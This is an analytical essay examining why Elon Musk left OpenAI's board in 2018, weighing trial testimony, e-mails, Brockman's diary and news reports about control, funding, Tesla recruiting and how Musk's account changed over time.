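OpenAI lost one prominent researcher to Musk's recruiting, as far as anyone has established, though he had hoped for more. Musk was accurate when he tweeted that Tesla was "competing for some of same people". But a reader would have pictured two employers competing for scarce researchers, and would not have known that Musk had directed Tesla's recruiting while he sat on OpenAI's board. His board seat also gave him unusually good access to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had even lent Karpathy to Tesla before Tesla hired him.

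### A director's duties

Savitt used the recruiting to argue that Musk had divided loyalties. Directors have a fiduciary duty to the organization they serve, so they must put its interests ahead of their own and those of their other companies. Savitt asked Musk whether, as a board member, he should have suggested that Karpathy stay at OpenAI and avoided poaching him.

Musk replied that people should be free to choose where they work. According to Bloomberg Government, he said he believed "it's a free world".

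Musk was right that Karpathy was free to change jobs, but Savitt was asking about Musk's obligations as a director. Even when an employee is free to take a job, a director may have a duty not to offer it, or at least to discuss it with the rest of the board first. Brockman's account suggests that Musk told him only after the deal was done.

Musk's better defence is that Karpathy had already decided to leave. If so, OpenAI would have lost him anyway, and hiring him did much less harm. That defence does not apply to the February 2018 plan, in which Musk proposed to "actively" recruit people who, as far as we know, did not intend to leave. The verdict did not settle the question.

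### Cause or result

Competition for staff can't by itself explain why Musk left. He hired Karpathy in June 2017, and three months later he was negotiating to lead a for-profit OpenAI. At that point he evidently thought he could recruit for Tesla and stay at OpenAI.

Musk had lost confidence that OpenAI could match Google, and after those negotiations failed he began to see Tesla as the better place to try. OpenAI says that he left intending to build an AGI competitor there, and his message to Newell supports this. Musk testified in 2026 that Tesla was not pursuing AGI "right now", but that is weak evidence of his intentions in 2018. A serious AI lab at Tesla would need researchers, and he knew many of the best candidates from OpenAI.

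The broader rivalry between Tesla and OpenAI was therefore probably a cause of Musk's departure. The plan to recruit three or four more people looks more like a result of his decision to leave, since he described it to Zilis afterwards. In his tweet, Musk gave the competition for staff as a reason for leaving but did not mention the rival lab that made those people so valuable to him.

Musk's departure can also be seen more favourably, since a director who intends to hire an organization's staff ought to leave its board. When he left, the conflict that OpenAI's announcement called "potential" already existed, because Karpathy had been at Tesla for eight months.

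## What Musk disagreed with, and whether they parted on good terms

Musk didn't say in his tweets which of the OpenAI team's plans he had disagreed with. He left the board a year before GPT-2 existed and OpenAI decided to withhold it, but because he was answering a post about GPT-2, a reader in 2019 could easily have supposed that he objected to the model or to that decision. He had also already accepted the idea of withholding research. In January 2016 he replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" (Exhibit 516).

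His arguments with the team in 2017 and 2018 were mostly about control and money.

### The negotiation over a for-profit company

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit from the start. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, he suggested that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. A year later he told colleagues at Neuralink that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because there was less sense of urgency (Exhibit 559). By the summer of 2017, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted a for-profit company, mainly to pay for computing power. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat top human players at Dota. That night Musk wrote to his co-founders, "This is the triggering event", and said it was time for OpenAI's next step.

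They then had to divide up the shares. A text message of 4 September described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. The message is a second-hand report of what Musk wanted. OpenAI attributes it to Zilis, while *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* attributes it to Brockman. His co-founders seem to have been willing to give Musk a majority at one point. That month Birchall sent him a table of what Birchall described as Sutskever and Brockman's proposed shareholdings, with 51.2% for Musk and 11.01% for each of the other three (Exhibit 153).

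In an e-mail on 13 September, Musk laid out a plan for the board in which he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", he wrote. He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, and on a board of 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. Two days later, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

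However, Musk's plan required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new member, so any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his four-to-three majority. He may not have intended this, since he wrote that he was "super tired" and that the terms were only approximately right. But Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary.

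On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote in an e-mail to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". As an example of how much control mattered to Musk, they said he had insisted on being chief executive even though he claimed to hate the job. They told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own financial returns.

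Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He soon added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". On 22 September Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else.

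Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". His complaint has some merit, because by their own account they were considering their "final commitment" when they realized they had made a mistake. But they had not signed anything, and they told him their reasons. His description of the for-profit talks as "brainstorming" is less convincing, because he had already registered the company.

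### Brockman's diary

The best evidence for Musk's side comes from Brockman's private journal. On 6 November 2017, about six weeks after Zilis's message, Brockman had breakfast with Sutskever and noted their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". They meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Brockman knew this might look dishonest. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". If they did convert OpenAI, he expected a nasty fight, in which "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

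OpenAI says the first of these passages was about Musk's demand that autumn for a commitment to the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever refused because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then start a for-profit company without his approval. OpenAI also says Musk and his staff knew the two preferred a for-profit company. The full entry partly supports OpenAI's explanation, because Brockman gave the risk of lying as his reason for not making the promise.

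Brockman testified that the line about stealing the nonprofit concerned whether to remove Musk from the board, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. They decided against removing him, and Musk left by his own choice. This explains why the question came up, but Brockman was writing about more than a board vote. He wrote that it would be wrong "to convert to a b-corp without him", and sixteen months later OpenAI announced a for-profit company in which Musk had no part. But by then Musk had resigned and Altman had sent him the term sheet.

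Musk's lawyers also used a line in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Brockman said he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion.

Brockman's diary shows that in November 2017 he and Sutskever wanted something they were reluctant to tell Musk about plainly. This supports Musk's complaint that they were not entirely honest with him, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to cheat him, since Brockman was writing down reasons not to do it. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that Musk was "super supportive" of their trying to raise money for the nonprofit, though Musk thought they would fail.

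### Digital tokens and Tesla

In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders considered raising the money through an initial coin offering. Zilis later described the idea to Musk as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests buyers would have paid for computing power before OpenAI could supply it. OpenAI says the goal was $10 billion and the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary. It also says Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January and told its leaders they had solved their long-term funding problem.

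Musk's surviving e-mails don't fully confirm this. On 21 January Altman told him that members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about the offering, and that he planned to consult the whole staff. Musk replied "Absolutely". He was agreeing to the consultation, but he evidently knew about the plan and was not yet opposing it. Ten days later he rejected the offering, saying OpenAI would lose its credibility. His co-founders were also having doubts by then, so the token plan is unlikely to be the disagreement he had in mind in 2019.

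Musk wanted Tesla to pay for the research instead. OpenAI says he had been arguing for a merger since the autumn, and had promised an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow rapidly. Late on 31 January Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a longer version of the argument. He wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete with Google, and that if it published its research, it might only be helping Google for free. A for-profit OpenAI could attract investors, he added, but building a product would take time away from research, and the investors might push it in the wrong direction.

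Karpathy's preferred solution was for OpenAI "to attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish its self-driving system, Tesla would sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the proposal to Sutskever and Brockman the next morning. He wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that OpenAI had no hope of rivalling Google without Tesla. He thought the chance of success was small even with Tesla's money.

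The others refused, and OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already warned in September that Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns, which did not fit OpenAI's mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* that Altman made a similar argument at trial. Musk left the board within three weeks of forwarding Karpathy's e-mail.

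### The e-mails of December 2018

Musk's opinion of OpenAI did not improve after he left. On 26 December 2018, less than eight weeks before the tweets, he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX.

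Altman took this well. He asked to meet to discuss how to increase the percentage, and said OpenAI had a good plan but was not carrying it out quickly enough. He wrote, "None of us want to be Bezos here!" Musk answered that OpenAI would "only get further behind" and that Altman was underestimating his competitors. They agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week (Exhibit 853).

These messages are the closest in time to the tweets of any in which Musk criticized OpenAI's plans. In the published parts, he complained about money and speed and wrote nothing about OpenAI betraying its charitable mission. He even urged OpenAI to raise far more money than any of its donors had given.

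### Two explanations for the break

OpenAI says Musk left because his co-founders refused to give him control. Musk says he was funding a charity whose leaders were misleading him.

Control clearly mattered to him. According to Lopatto, he also seems to have suggested in this period that Zilis, Birchall and another close aide, Sam Teller, join OpenAI's board so that he would control the nonprofit. But he stayed for five months after his co-founders objected to his terms. OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about why he left. In its December 2024 post, it wrote that he "walked away" when he didn't get majority equity and full control. In January 2026, it wrote that by February 2018 he had decided OpenAI could not raise enough money. Altman gave both reasons at trial, saying that Musk "really had lost confidence in the organization" and "didn't want to be associated with something he couldn't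 control" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

Evidence from the time also supports Musk's explanation. In September 2017 he already feared that he was paying for his co-founders' future startup, and Brockman's diary suggests he had some reason to. But his preference for Tesla fits his explanation badly. He testified that a for-profit company may help a nonprofit but "can't become the main thing". One of the options Zilis drew up for him was to make OpenAI a subsidiary of Tesla, a car maker with public shareholders, which would have made the for-profit company the main thing.

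The disagreement Musk mentioned in his tweet was probably about whether OpenAI could compete with Google on its own. The failed negotiation over control made that argument harder to settle, because his co-founders had refused to let him run a for-profit OpenAI and did not want to work for him at Tesla. He may also have been thinking of his co-founders' honesty, but he did not raise it in the messages from the weeks before he left.

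### The farewell meeting

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says he encouraged them to pursue the billions of dollars a year they hoped to raise, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could obtain that much money.

Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, was then a safety researcher who had joined full-time two months earlier. He testified that Musk said he was leaving because of a new conflict of interest, as Tesla would be hiring from the same pool of researchers, and that Musk also indicated a general lack of confidence in OpenAI's path. Musk's tweets a year later were very close to this, so whatever he left out of them, he does not seem to have invented those two reasons later. In the reported testimony, Achiam does not mention Musk's workload.

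Musk then talked about what might happen if DeepMind reached AGI first, and Achiam thought Musk wanted to race DeepMind to it. Achiam called this unsafe and reckless in front of the 50 or 60 people at the meeting. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass", Achiam told the jury, adding, "This was not friendly." Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* that Musk had denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have told someone, "don't be a jackass".

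Achiam has a strong interest in the outcome, since his shares in OpenAI are worth more than $10 million. But The American Bazaar (2026) reported that his colleagues gave him a trophy soon afterwards, engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety". One of them was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The judge did not admit the trophy as evidence. The inscription would fit either man's version of the words, but it makes a complete absence of any quarrel hard to believe.

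Achiam argued for caution and thought Musk wanted to move too fast. If this was one of the disagreements Musk had in mind, it was nearly the opposite of what his reputation would suggest.

### Whether the terms were good

Relations had been much worse in 2017. Brockman testified that when the co-founders refused Musk control at a meeting that August, Musk stormed around the table. "I thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said. Musk then took a painting of a Tesla, a gift Sutskever had commissioned for him, and asked Brockman and Sutskever when they would be leaving OpenAI. If TechCrunch has the date right, they kept negotiating for about three weeks, and by 13 September Musk was writing that he had "a really good feeling about this". In a thank-you note on New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" (Exhibit 98). Musk and the others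 could quarrel badly and be friendly again within weeks, so it is risky to judge the whole parting by one angry exchange.

Altman testified that he was "annoyed" when Musk resigned, and that OpenAI's staff worried about funding and whether Musk would take revenge. But he also called the departure a "morale boost". He said Musk had demoralized some important researchers, partly by wanting to rank them by their accomplishments. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes the relieved employees as those who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach. Altman also said that Musk had "abandoned us" and that "We were left for dead". He said this as a defendant eight years later, and his friendly reply in December 2018 shows no such bitterness.

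Zilis's phrase "weird half breakup" describes the split well, but her memory of it is questionable. Lopatto reported that cross-examination revealed she had not recalled it at her deposition. The facts that support the description are more reliable. Musk kept paying the rent, and he and Altman kept meeting and writing to each other. Even OpenAI, in a post attacking Musk, conceded that "For a time, the split with Elon seemed amicable."

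"Good terms" therefore fairly described how Musk and Altman were dealing with each other in February 2019. It was a generous description of the parting itself, because it left out the failed negotiation, the quarrel at the farewell meeting, and Musk's plan to recruit OpenAI's staff.

### How Musk's explanation changed

Musk's public tone changed in September 2020, when Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence for GPT-3. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The licence he objected to was new, so the post does not contradict his 2019 tweets. He and Altman were also still on speaking terms. In October Musk told Altman privately that OpenAI should avoid appearing hypocritical and "At least change the name", but late that month he agreed to talk when Altman asked for advice on Microsoft's next investment.

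In October 2022, Musk called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch" in a text to Altman (Exhibit 296). In March 2023, he asked publicly how a nonprofit to which he had donated about $100 million "somehow became a $30B market cap for-profit". When he testified, he put the donations at $38 million. Also in March 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Musk had offered to lead OpenAI and left when the others turned him down, according to Fortune (2023). This explanation was very different from those in the 2018 announcement and the tweets.

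At trial, Musk said he had begun to lose trust in his co-founders in 2017 because they wanted to "get rich" from a charity. He no longer described a disagreement about plans, and he said little about his workload or the competition for staff, two of his main reasons in 2019. His account now centred on the for-profit structure, which he had not mentioned in the tweets.

Some of the change is understandable, since Musk could not have complained in February 2019 about Microsoft's investment, which came later that year. He may also have seen the events of 2017 differently once OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He told the jury that suspecting someone might steal your car is not the same as knowing they have stolen it. That would explain how he distrusted OpenAI's leaders in 2018 and still parted from them politely. It was also a convenient position for his lawsuit, because he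 needed to have been suspicious early enough to justify cutting off his donations, but not so certain that he should have sued before the deadline.
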